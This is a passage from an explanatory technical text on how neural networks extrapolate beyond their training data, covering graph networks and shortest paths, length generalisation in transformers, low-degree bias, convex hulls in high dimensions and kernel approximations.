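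The method helped little with images more similar to the training data. Average confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100 photographs and rose from 74% to 75% on scene photographs. Scaling up the inputs could also still push confidence to 99.9%. The median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. On MNIST it rose to about 3 × 10¹⁵, far beyond any realistic input.

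#### A loss with a cautious default

Kang and colleagues use the movement towards the optimal constant solution instead of preventing it. In their test, a system earned 1 point for a correct class, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so abstaining is the best option under the optimal constant solution.

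On four datasets, the reward-predicting system abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and its advantage over an ordinary classifier grew. The comparison somewhat favours it, because the ordinary classifier had no rule for abstaining. The upper limit came from a classifier that abstained when its confidence fell below a threshold calibrated on the unfamiliar images. The reward-predicting system came fairly close to that limit without access to those images.

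### When is a bounded answer the wrong one?

Whether a limit on the output helps depends on what is being predicted and how harmful errors would be. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose control network receives a camera image brighter than any in training. Limiting the voltages could prevent a dangerous movement, even if the resulting voltages are wrong. They also point out that some trends should continue beyond the training data, and that layer normalisation does not solve the problem of extrapolation.

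The haulage firm has such a trend. If a truck uses 30 litres per 100 kilometres and the training trips end at 100 kilometres, a network that levels off near the edge of the data might predict 35 litres for a 1,000-kilometre trip that needs about 300. A ReLU network with the right slope would be much closer. Even if the true curve levels off, as it does for the settling building, a bounded network can level off at the wrong value.

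When outputs move towards the training average, they can also hide an error. A network trained with squared error outputs a single number, and a number near that average looks like any other prediction. If the network also predicts a standard deviation, the optimal constant solution includes a large standard deviation, which can serve as a warning.

For classifiers, the optimal constant solution is cautious only if the classes are reasonably balanced. If 99% of the scans in a medical dataset show healthy patients, a classifier that reverts to the class shares will label an unfamiliar scan healthy with 99% confidence. Predicting rewards does not automatically fix this. With the same rewards as before, always answering "healthy" scores 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.95 points on average, compared with 0 for abstaining. The system would abstain by default only if the penalty for missing a sick patient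 exceeded 99 points.

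## Can an architecture make a network continue the right rule?

The haulage firm needs a network that continues the correct trend, so limiting the output doesn't help. A plain ReLU network can continue the trend correctly only if it is nearly straight along every ray. But a larger network can consist of several small MLPs with fixed operations between them, such as taking a minimum. If the fixed operations carry out all the nonlinear steps of a task, the MLPs only have to learn linear steps, which ReLU networks can continue correctly. Xu and colleagues call this *linear algorithmic alignment* and propose that it explains many successes outside the training data.

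### Shortest paths

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that connect some of them, like towns and the roads between them. The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a starting town to every other town by repeating one update:

d[k][u] = the minimum, over all neighbours v of u, of (d[k−1][v] + w(v, u)).

Here w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u, and d[k][u] is the shortest distance to u along at most k roads. Suppose the roads are S–A (length 1), S–B (4), A–B (2), A–T (6) and B–T (1), and S is the starting town.

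| Round | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | ∞ |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In round 3, the route to T through A has length 1 + 6 = 7 and the route through B has length 3 + 1 = 4, so the new distance is 4.

A *graph neural network* (GNN) has a similar structure. Each node holds a list of numbers. In every round, an MLP computes a message from each neighbour's numbers and the edge length, and the network combines the messages into the node's new numbers. If it combines them by taking the minimum, the MLP only has to add a distance and a length. Addition is linear, so a ReLU network that has learned to add on short roads can also add correctly on long ones.

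Most GNNs add up the messages instead. This can work inside the training range, because the MLPs can make the sum approximate a minimum. For example, each message could be e^(−2a), where a is the length of the route through that neighbour, and the next MLP could compute −½ ln of the total. For routes of length 7 and 4 this gives 3.999, close to the correct answer of 4. But both functions are curved, and a ReLU network can only approximate them over a limited range.

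Further out, the sum loses the length of the shorter route. Beyond its last bend, a message that depends only on the route length a has the form pa + q, so the messages for routes of length a and b add up to p(a + b) + 2q. Routes of length 40 and 70 then give the same total as routes of length 50 and 60, so any later MLP gives the same output for both pairs, although the correct answers are 40 and 50.

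### Larger graphs

Xu and colleagues tested this idea on two graph tasks. One was to find a graph's maximum degree, the largest number of neighbours that any node has. The networks first summed the messages from each node's neighbours, which amounts to counting the neighbours, and then took either the sum or the maximum over all nodes. They were trained on 5,000 graphs with 20 to 30 nodes and tested on graphs with 50 to 100. The networks that took the maximum made clearly smaller errors.

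For shortest paths, the training graphs had 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths from 1 to 5, and the test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes and edge lengths up to 10. Networks that took the minimum over neighbours extrapolated better than those that summed the messages. In both tasks, the choice mattered much less inside the training range. The tests were moderate, however, because the maximum edge length only doubled and the researchers chose start and end points close enough together for three rounds to suffice. The networks therefore did not have to handle longer chains of steps.

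Xu and colleagues also prove that GNNs that combine values only by summing cannot extrapolate the maximum degree. They state in the proof that a maximum can't be built from linear pieces. This is wrong for a fixed number of inputs, because max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b), which a plain ReLU network that receives both numbers can compute exactly. These GNNs fail because they sum the values, as in the shortest-path example.

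A network with the right architecture still needs suitable training data. For a simple, infinitely wide GNN that takes the maximum, Xu and colleagues describe each training graph by four numbers: its largest and smallest degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. If the resulting lists span all four dimensions, the network learns the maximum degree exactly. Cycles fail this condition because every node in them has degree 2, and networks trained on cycles had larger errors. Complete graphs, in which every node is connected to every other, also fail it because their largest and smallest degrees are equal. Networks trained on complete graphs nevertheless extrapolated well, so the condition is not necessary.

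### Changing the inputs instead of the wiring

The nonlinear step can also happen before the data reach the network. Xu and colleagues trained GNNs to predict the velocities of three bodies that attract each other by gravity. In the training data, the bodies were at least 30 metres apart. In one test the bodies were 1 to 20 metres apart, and in another their masses were twice as large. Gravity becomes nine times as strong when the distance falls from 30 metres to 10, and a straight line extended from the training data would not predict that increase.

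The researchers then gave the network an extra input for each pair of bodies u and v,

m_v(x_v − x_u) / ‖x_v − x_u‖³,

where m is mass and x is position. This adds no information, because the network already received the masses and positions. But the new velocity is now approximately the old velocity plus a constant times the sum of these inputs, which is linear. Predictions improved for both unfamiliar distances and unfamiliar masses.

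In an even simpler case, Aguilar and colleagues trained tanh networks on a sine wave, and only the one that received sin x and cos x instead of x continued the wave correctly. The inputs x and x + 2π have the same sine and cosine, so for this network every test input between π and 3π was the same as an input from the training window. Replacing x with sin x and cos x also reduced the error of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, from 226.2% to 0.1% without any retraining.

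Suitable coordinates do not always make a network continue the right rule. When Aguilar and colleagues gave TabPFN the logarithms of the inputs and answers for x², its error was 85.4%, and it failed as the MLP had in the earlier example. The logarithms of the inputs ran from 0 to 0.69 in training and up to 2.30 in the test. TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of the training answers.

#### Why the data could not choose the coordinates

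A network that receives only sin x and cos x repeats its output every 2π, whatever its weights are. Choosing these inputs therefore means assuming that the target repeats. Data from a single period can't confirm this, because they contain no repetition. The degree-9 polynomial from the earlier example fits the same window almost as well, and if it had been the true function, the network with sine and cosine inputs would have had an error of 99.8% beyond the window.

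The limit that Aguilar and colleagues prove for telling two processes apart also applies to choosing coordinates. If each process is simple in different coordinates, data that fit both processes equally well are not enough to tell which coordinates to use. Data from a second period would help, because the sine and the polynomial differ greatly there.

Pretraining can instead determine which rule a model continues. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, was given values of the polynomial and continued them as a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% relative to the sine and 99.8% relative to the polynomial. Its tendency to produce the sine came from its design and earlier training. That tendency might often be right on real data, but it was wrong here.

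### Networks that multiply

If the target is a polynomial, the useful nonlinear step is multiplication. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, study networks in which every layer after the first computes new ReLU values from the original input and multiplies them, unit by unit, by the previous layer's values. Far along a ray, each ReLU value changes linearly with the distance t, so the product of N such values is a polynomial in t of degree at most N. Wu and colleagues prove that infinitely wide networks of this kind also extrapolate this way.

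They also claim that a network with two factors should continue a quadratic target exactly if the training inputs include d perpendicular points of length 1 and their opposites. This condition can't be sufficient in general. With two inputs, the target x₁x₂ is zero at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and so is the target that is zero everywhere. Both targets give the same training data at these points, so the training set also needs points where both inputs are nonzero.

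In experiments, a multiplying network trained on data in all directions continued x₁² + x₂² well beyond that data, but it failed when both inputs were always positive in training. On a cubic target, it followed the curve closely beyond the data, while an ordinary ReLU network continued in a straight line.

In another test, networks had to give the result of an arithmetic operation on two handwritten digits. Ninety of the 100 possible pairs appeared in training and the other ten in the test, so the task involved new combinations rather than larger numbers. Multiplication raised the accuracy of convolutional networks on new pairs from 61.7% to 82.5%, although the results varied by about ten percentage points between runs. For fully connected networks, accuracy on new pairs rose from 43.6% to 55.4%, but accuracy on familiar pairs fell from 98.0% to 92.6%.

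Multiplication also makes mistakes grow faster. If a network with three factors gets the coefficient of t³ wrong by 0.01, the error is 0.01 at t = 1 but 10 at t = 10 and 10,000 at t = 100.

### Longer strings

Architectures that help with longer inputs often do so by giving the network a step it can repeat. Suppose a network has to decide whether a string of a's and b's contains an odd number of b's. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and applies the same learned update after each. If it has learned to switch between "even" and "odd" at every b, a longer string only requires more switches. Reversing a string is harder, because no fixed number of internal states is enough to remember strings of every length.

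The *Chomsky hierarchy* classifies such tasks by the memory they need. Regular tasks need only a fixed number of states. Context-free tasks also need a stack, a pile from which only the top item is accessible, and context-sensitive tasks need a tape with access to every position. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to test whether this classification predicts which networks generalise to longer strings (*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, 2022). They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The table shows the number of tasks on which each architecture reached an average accuracy of at least 90% on the longer strings.

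| Tasks | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | RNN with stack | RNN with tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (4) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Context-free (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Context-sensitive (7) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The three RNN columns follow the hierarchy fairly well. The LSTM, an RNN with a more elaborate memory, can also count, which let it solve a sorting task above its expected level. Transformers do not follow the hierarchy. Although the odd-or-even task is regular, the transformer's accuracy on it was 52%, about the same as guessing.

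The successful networks seem to have learned the intended procedures. When reversing a string, the RNN with a stack placed each symbol on the stack until the string ended, then removed the symbols one by one. Small numerical errors can still accumulate over many steps, which may be why accuracy sometimes fell slightly on longer inputs.

These scores are the best of ten random seeds and several settings, so they show what an architecture can learn rather than what a typical run learns. Results for unfamiliar inputs can vary widely between seeds. The transformers also had to answer without generating intermediate steps, unlike many current language models.

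### How a transformer represents positions

Attention ignores the order of its inputs, so a transformer needs separate information about each symbol's position. Delétang and colleagues tried five options, from no position information to encodings that represent the distance between symbols. Even with the best option for each task, transformers failed on 13 of the 15 tasks. A likely reason is that longer strings produce position values that never occurred in training. The first layer's values looked similar for strings of length 40 and 50 but completely different for length 150.

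Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, show how the position encoding affects a simplified model in which attention depends only on positions. With an absolute encoding, the model in effect has a separate weight for each pair of positions. As in the earlier examples, the training data leave some weights unconstrained. Training on strings of length 10 doesn't constrain the weights for position 11 onwards, and these stay close to zero if the starting weights are tiny.

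With a *relative* encoding, the model has one weight for each distance. If it learns to use the symbol three places back, it can do so at position 500 as well as at position 10. But if it trains only on strings of length 10, it can't learn a rule that uses the symbol 50 places back. Chen and colleagues prove that the relative version generalises exactly when every distance the rule uses occurs in the training strings.

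The format of the input can spoil this advantage. In an addition such as "123 + 45 =", matching digits are not always the same number of places apart, because the numbers differ in length. Chen and colleagues therefore designed an encoding that compares distances to markers such as "+" and "=". It handled small increases in length, succeeding on five-digit additions after training on four-digit ones, and on copying strings of up to ten symbols after training on up to five. An ordinary relative encoding failed on both tasks.

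### How long do the training strings have to be?

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no general method can calculate how long the training strings must be for even an ideal learner to succeed on all longer ones. The paper describes transformers by equivalent programs in C-RASP, a small language that can count symbols and compare the counts. The ideal learner knows the maximum size of the program and sees the correct answer for every string up to some length N. For programs with at least two levels of counting, no algorithm can calculate a large enough N from that maximum size.

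The proof uses equations in whole numbers. For every such equation, there is a program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different symbols solve the equation. If the shortest string that encodes a solution has a million symbols, then on all shorter strings this program gives the same answers as one that rejects everything. A learner therefore needs strings of at least a million symbols to tell the two programs apart. Since no algorithm can decide in general whether such an equation has a solution, none can calculate how long the strings must be. Like the earlier pair x and x + c·max(0, x − 1), the two programs agree on inputs up to some size and differ on some larger ones.

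The outlook is somewhat better for transformers that round all their calculations to a fixed precision, as real hardware does. Yang and colleagues prove that strings whose length is exponential in the size of the program are then sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Ordinary tasks can require much shorter strings. According to earlier results they cite, the length needed for deciding whether a string has more a's than b's grows only with the square of the constants in the program.

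The length of the training examples can matter more than their number or the size of the model. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters failed on 20-digit additions after training on 15-digit ones, whereas training on 30 digits could lead to success on 60. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) show theoretically that, for fixed-precision transformers, using longer training strings can be exponentially more efficient than using more strings.

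More training can even make transformers worse at handling longer texts. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), transformers with weight decay did best on longer texts after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then deteriorated. Without weight decay, they peaked at 44,000 steps, with a 55% higher score on the long-text benchmark RULER, but that score later fell to almost half. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, substantially reduced the problem. Weight decay therefore hurt performance here, although it helped transformers combine familiar operations in the experiments described earlier.

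Processing text step by step does not fully solve the problem either. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that alternatives that need less computation than standard attention, including recurrent state-space models, often fail at lengths that did not occur in training. One way around this is to keep each piece of the input short. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that solve Sudokus in segments and summarise their progress after each one. The total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude between training and test, but the segments stayed about the same length. Like the sine and cosine inputs, this method turns an unfamiliar case into familiar ones, and the paper calls it significantly simpler than generalising to longer inputs.

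### Which function do networks choose for missing combinations?

Some networks handle missing combinations of input values predictably even when their architecture was not designed for the task. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies this for inputs that are each either 1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of different inputs, and its *degree* is the number of inputs in the longest product. The researchers left certain combinations out of the training data and found that several kinds of network tend to learn the function that fits the training data with as little weight as possible on the products of highest degree.

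Take the target x₀x₁, which is 1 if the two inputs are equal and −1 if they differ, and suppose that they are never both −1 in training.

| x₀ | x₁ | Target x₀x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (not in training) | 1 | −3 |

The function x₀ + x₁ − 1 fits all the training data and has degree 1 instead of 2. A network that learns it outputs −3 for the missing combination, which is not a possible answer.

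Abbe and colleagues prove this preference for very wide networks that train only their output weights, if the target depends on a few of the d inputs and d is large. With a suitable activation function, a product of k inputs makes up only about 1/dᵏ of the squared output of a random hidden unit. To produce a product of two inputs, the squared output weights must therefore be about d times as large as for a single input. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights, so it favours products of fewer inputs. With z² as the activation function, single inputs have no advantage over products of two, and with ReLU the preference exists but is weaker.

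In experiments with 15 inputs, transformers whose attention covers the whole input came very close to the lowest-degree solution. MLPs with four hidden layers learned a mixture of this solution and the true function. Transformers that had no position encoding and could attend only to earlier positions gave less consistent results. When the target was x₀x₁ and x₀ was always 1 in training, they learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁ on average. When x₁ was always 1 instead, they learned almost exactly x₀.

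This preference can explain some failures on longer inputs. Suppose the target is the product of 15 inputs, each 1 or −1, and no training example has more than ten −1s. A polynomial of degree 10 fits all these examples, so a network with this preference learns that polynomial instead of the product. Abbe and colleagues prove that the polynomial's average squared error is more than a million, although every correct answer is 1 or −1. In their experiment, an MLP learned less of the full product as they lowered the maximum number of −1s per training example.

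#### The choice depends on the architecture

Chen and colleagues show that the meaning of "lowest degree" depends on the architecture, because each architecture has its own basic functions. For example, if the target is 4x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂ is always 1 in training, a wide network with fixed random hidden units tends to learn 4x₁ + 3, which is wrong by 6 when x₂ is −1. If the network instead receives only z = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, the linear function of z that fits the data is 5z, which equals 4x₁ + 3x₂, so the network continues the target correctly.

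Chen and colleagues' own version of this example also gives the network the perpendicular combination 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂. That version doesn't work, because the network can then produce 4x₁ + 3 again, with squared coefficients that add up to 16 instead of 25. To change what the network learns here, the architecture has to rule out a function the network could otherwise produce, which rotating the inputs alone does not do.

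There is also a proof that no architecture is best in general. Any two ways of extrapolating from the training data have the same error when averaged over all the functions that agree with that data. One architecture can therefore do better than another only on some of these functions, such as those that matter in practice.

### Does this just build in the answer?

The gravity experiment supports this objection most clearly. The extra input is Newton's law of gravitation apart from a constant, so the network had little left to learn. Similarly, the shortest-path network takes a minimum because the Bellman-Ford algorithm does. Someone who already knows the rule may not need a neural network. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right nonlinear steps often requires expert knowledge or an extensive search over architectures.

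The objection is weaker for components that help with many tasks. The RNN with a tape passed 11 of the 15 tasks, including reversing strings, duplicating them and adding binary numbers. The tape is a kind of memory and doesn't contain a rule for any of these tasks. The network had to learn from short examples when to write, move and read, and it learned different procedures for different tasks.

Some of the design choices suit these tasks, though. For example, the tape includes jumps, which the network used to return to the start of a string when duplicating it. The architecture also failed at multiplication and square roots, and each task needed a separately trained network.

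Architectures therefore differ in how much they build in, and in how much they prevent a network from learning. A graph network in which each node takes the minimum of its neighbours' messages cannot count neighbours, because the minimum of three identical messages is the same as the minimum of 30. It would fail at the maximum-degree task, which needs a sum at this step. Similarly, a network that receives only sin x and cos x cannot follow a rising trend.

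## What does high input dimension change?

Most of the worked examples so far had one or two input dimensions. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. In so many dimensions, almost every new input lies outside the convex hull of the training data, and almost any two unrelated inputs are nearly at right angles to each other.

### Nearly every new input is outside the hull

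The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages. With one input dimension, it is the interval from the smallest to the largest training value. With 1,000 training values, a new value from the same distribution falls outside this interval 0.2% of the time.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count any prediction outside the convex hull of the training data as extrapolation. They argue that above about 100 dimensions, practically all new inputs fall outside the hull, even those from the training distribution. The appendix of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* explains that this happens because volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius, and it takes a great many points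 to surround one so close to the edge.

For N training points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, Balestriero and colleagues give the threshold

N = 2^(d/2) / d.

The cited theorem concerns whether any of the N points lies inside the hull of the others. This happens with far fewer points than are needed for a typical new point to fall inside, so the stated threshold for a new point to go from almost certainly outside the hull to almost certainly inside is much too low. Even that threshold is about 10¹³ points for d = 100, far more than any image dataset contains.

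Suppose the ball has radius 1 and y lies in the hull of x₁, …, x_N. Since y is a weighted average of the xᵢ, y·y is the same weighted average of the products y·xᵢ, so at least one xᵢ has y·xᵢ ≥ y·y. Then y lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to that xᵢ. Each of these smaller balls has at most 1/2^d of the total volume, so together they cover at most N/2^d. With d = 100 and 10¹³ training points, a new point therefore has a chance of less than one in 10¹⁷ of falling inside the hull. The expected number of training points inside the hull of the others is at most N²/2^d. This bound reaches 1 at N = 2^(d/2), which is where the quoted threshold comes from.

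Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, show that when d is large and there are (d/2x)^(d/2) training points, a new point falls inside their convex hull with probability about e^(−x). In 100 dimensions, an even chance requires roughly 10⁹³ training points. The number needed depends strongly on how the data are distributed. If the training points are random corners of a cube, an earlier result that Bonnet and colleagues cite shows that their hull fills almost the whole cube once N exceeds about 1.21^d, which is only a few hundred million for d = 100.

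### Images and learned features

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. They cropped the images to their centres or shrank them, leaving at most 147 numbers per image. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell roughly exponentially as this number grew, and became negligible well before the full image size.

Test images might fall inside the hull more often when they are represented by a network's internal features instead of pixels. To check this, the researchers randomly selected some of the 512 features computed by ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network trained on ImageNet. For comparison, they also used random linear mixtures of the pixels. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull.

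| Dataset | 10 pixel mixtures | 30 pixel mixtures | 10 trained features | 30 trained features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83% | 0% | 95% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 89% | 15% | 92% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 81% | 22% | 90% | 1% |

If a point is outside the hull when only some of its coordinates are used, it is also outside when all of them are used. The shares of points inside the hull therefore cannot be higher with all 512 features.

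### Which dimension counts?

Images are highly structured, but whether their dimension is small depends on which of three definitions is used. The *ambient dimension* is the number of input coordinates, the *intrinsic dimension* is the number of variables needed to describe the data, and the *hull dimension* is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data.

Suppose each picture is a row of 100 pixels, exactly one of which is bright. The ambient dimension is 100. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because the position of the bright pixel describes the whole picture. The hull dimension is 99. If the bright pixel was never at position 50 in training, a picture with it there is outside the hull, since pixel 50 is black in every average of the training pictures. For example, averaging the pictures for positions 49 and 51 gives two half-bright pixels, not one bright pixel at position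 50. Adding 1,000 pixels that are always black would raise the ambient dimension to 1,100 but leave the other two unchanged.

Balestriero and colleagues used simulations to compare how ambient, intrinsic and hull dimension affect the number of training points needed to keep new points inside the hull. When the data came from a normal distribution in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding ambient dimensions did not change this number. When the data lay on a curve running around the corners of a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), the number rose with the hull dimension, although the intrinsic dimension was always 1. They conclude that the hull dimension determines how many points are needed, and that this number grows exponentially with it.

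The first half of this conclusion is too simple, and the second does not hold for every dataset. The curvature and distribution of the data matter as well as the hull dimension. On a circle the hull dimension is only 2, but a new point on the circle lies outside the hull of any finite number of others. By contrast, a path along 100 straight edges of a simplex has a high hull dimension, but a new point on it is inside the hull once there are training points on either side of it on the same edge. With about 2,000 random training points, 90% of new points would be inside.

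### Is the hull a good measure of difficulty?

Image networks classify most test photographs correctly even though nearly all of them lie outside the convex hull of the training data. Night photographs also lie outside the hull of daytime photographs, but a network trained on daytime photographs may fail on them. Whether an input is outside the hull therefore can't indicate which predictions to trust. Balestriero and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call for geometric definitions that fit generalisation better. Their result doesn't show that networks predict well outside the support of the training distribution, because an ordinary test photograph is inside that support.

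Whether a point is inside the hull also depends on the coordinates. If the training points lie on a circle, a new point on that circle is outside their hull in the plane, but its angle lies between those of two training points. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, to find such coordinates for the last hidden layer of several networks. A few coordinates were enough, and better models needed fewer. In these coordinates, most test inputs were inside the hull.

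Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, reports that test images lie outside the hull even in a learned space of 64 features. The two findings are compatible, because compression can move points from outside the hull to inside it. Balestriero and colleagues demonstrated this with the corners of high-dimensional cubes. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but eight common methods for drawing them in two dimensions all lost this property. Bonnasse-Gahot found that, even in his compressed coordinates, other measures of closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did.

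| Measure of distance | Ordinary test photograph | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the support | no | can't be checked exactly from a finite sample |
| Outside the hull | almost always | doesn't separate familiar from unfamiliar images |
| Pixel distance to the nearest training image | often large | images can be close in pixels but far apart in learned features, and vice versa |
| Distance in learned features | usually smaller than for unfamiliar images | misses changes that the features ignore |
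| Classifier that tells new data from training data | score near 0.5 | describes a dataset rather than one input |

Kang and colleagues used this classifier to measure how unfamiliar a dataset was. Yousefzadeh found that pixels and learned features give different results, and he describes how far test images lie outside the hull as "significant yet limited".

He also argues that a model needs spare parameters to control its decision boundaries outside the hull separately from those inside. For example, two straight lines that differ by at most 0.01 between −1 and 1 differ by at most 0.1 at x = 10. But two polynomials of degree 9 that are equally close on that interval can differ by 2.5 billion at x = 10.

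### Unrelated inputs are nearly at right angles

The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, with either sign. If we rotate the coordinate system so that the first direction points along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and are equally large on average, so the squared cosine averages 1/d.

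The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.1 for d = 100 and 0.018 for d = 3,072. Among 50,000 random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the most closely aligned pair has a cosine of about 0.11. Distances also become more uniform. If all 3,072 coordinates are independent and have variance 1, two random points are about 78 apart, and the nearest of 50,000 training points to a new point is about 75 away.

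This has a large effect on very wide networks. In a fully connected network with normally distributed starting weights, the kernel between two inputs of the same length depends only on the cosine c of the angle between them, so we can write it as h(c). Near zero,

h(c) ≈ h(0) + h′(0)·c + ½h″(0)·c².

With c = 0.018, c² is about 0.0003, so the first two terms are usually enough for two different inputs. They aren't enough for an input and itself, where c = 1. The table K of similarities among the training inputs is therefore approximately

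K ≈ h(0)·J + h′(0)·C + [h(1) − h(0) − h′(0)]·I,

where J is filled with ones, C contains the cosines, and I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

In the wide-network formula, the training answers contribute a weighted sum of similarities at a new input x, a₁h(c₁) + … + aₙh(cₙ), where cᵢ is the cosine between x and training input i. Replacing each h(cᵢ) with its linear approximation h(0) + h′(0)·cᵢ gives a constant plus a linear function of x. The diagonal term plays the same role as the penalty in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. It also lets the network fit every training answer exactly, by adding a correction at each training input that is almost zero elsewhere.

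When the input dimension is high, the activation function affects the network mainly through three numbers. The table lists them for networks with one hidden layer and no biases, divided by h(1) so that each row adds up to 1.

| Activation function | Constant, h(0) | Linear, h′(0) | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| z² | 0.14 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Sine, totals of typical size 1 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
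| Sine, totals of typical size 3 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

When there are about as many training examples as input dimensions, a ReLU network and a sine network with small weights both give something close to linear regression, although their outputs look completely different when the input has only one dimension. A network with the activation z² can learn only a constant. A sine network with large weights memorises the training answers and predicts almost zero at other inputs.

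### How many examples does a curve take?

In *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, El Karoui (2010) proved that, as the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in proportion, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the error in the approximation for K goes to zero. His version also accounts for the quadratic term. Each c² is only about 1/d, but a row of K contains about d of them, so their sum doesn't vanish. He adds their average to the constant term, and their fluctuations disappear in the limit. He warns that nonlinear methods based on such kernels may behave like linear ones.

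His theorem requires h to be smooth near the diagonal, but the ReLU kernel has an infinite slope there. *The spectrum of random kernel matrices* (2012) extends the result to rougher kernels, and *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (2022) extends it to sample sizes that grow as a power of d.

With more examples, a kernel method can learn the higher-degree terms, one degree at a time. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, consider d-dimensional inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and any kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs. If the number of examples is clearly between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹, no such method can do better than the best polynomial of degree k. Kernel ridge regression reaches this limit if the kernel's first k coefficients are large enough. The number of examples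 needed grows with d at the same rate as the number of coefficients in a general polynomial of degree k, which is about dᵏ/k!. When d = 100, there are 101 coefficients for degree 1, 5,151 for degree 2 and 176,851 for degree 3.

The limit applies even if the target uses only one of the inputs. To learn anything about x₁³ − 3x₁, a kernel method needs about d³ examples, or a million for d = 100. The following table applies the formula of Ghorbani and colleagues to a single-ReLU target, max(0, w·x).

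| Number of examples | For d = 100 | Degree learned | Smallest possible error, as a share of the target's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| d to d² | 100 to 10,000 | 1 | 27% |
| d² to d³ | 10,000 to 1 million | 2 | 3.3% |
| d³ to d⁴ | 1 million to 100 million | 3 | 3.3% |

The third row shows no improvement because this target has no cubic part. The theorem describes the limit of large d, so the steps are more gradual at d = 100.

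Simulations with a limited number of hidden units showed a similar barrier. With 30 and 50 inputs, networks linearised around their random starting weights approximated the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all inputs no better than a constant did. Networks with first-layer weights chosen to suit the target did clearly better.

The limit also affects the initial function f₀. With between d and d² training examples, a wide network can reconstruct only the constant and linear parts of f₀ from its values at the training inputs. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the remaining parts make up about 18% of the mean square of f₀. They remain in the trained function at both ordinary and distant test inputs.

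### Why real images escape these limits

These results assume that the data vary about equally in all directions, or at least that no small set of directions dominates. Raw photographs don't meet this assumption. Suppose the pixels of two unrelated images vary independently around an average brightness of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Because all the values are positive, the cosine between the images is about 0.8 instead of 0. Subtracting the average brightness removes this effect, but neighbouring pixels are still strongly correlated.

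If ten directions accounted for 90% of the variance of CIFAR images in equal shares, and the other 3,062 shared the rest, the typical cosine between two images would be about 0.28, the same as for random directions in 12 dimensions. A cosine this large makes the quadratic and higher terms of h matter. El Karoui recommends plotting the squared lengths of the inputs and the inner products between different inputs before applying the theory to real data. The theory is probably a poor guide unless the squared lengths cluster around one value and the inner products cluster around zero.

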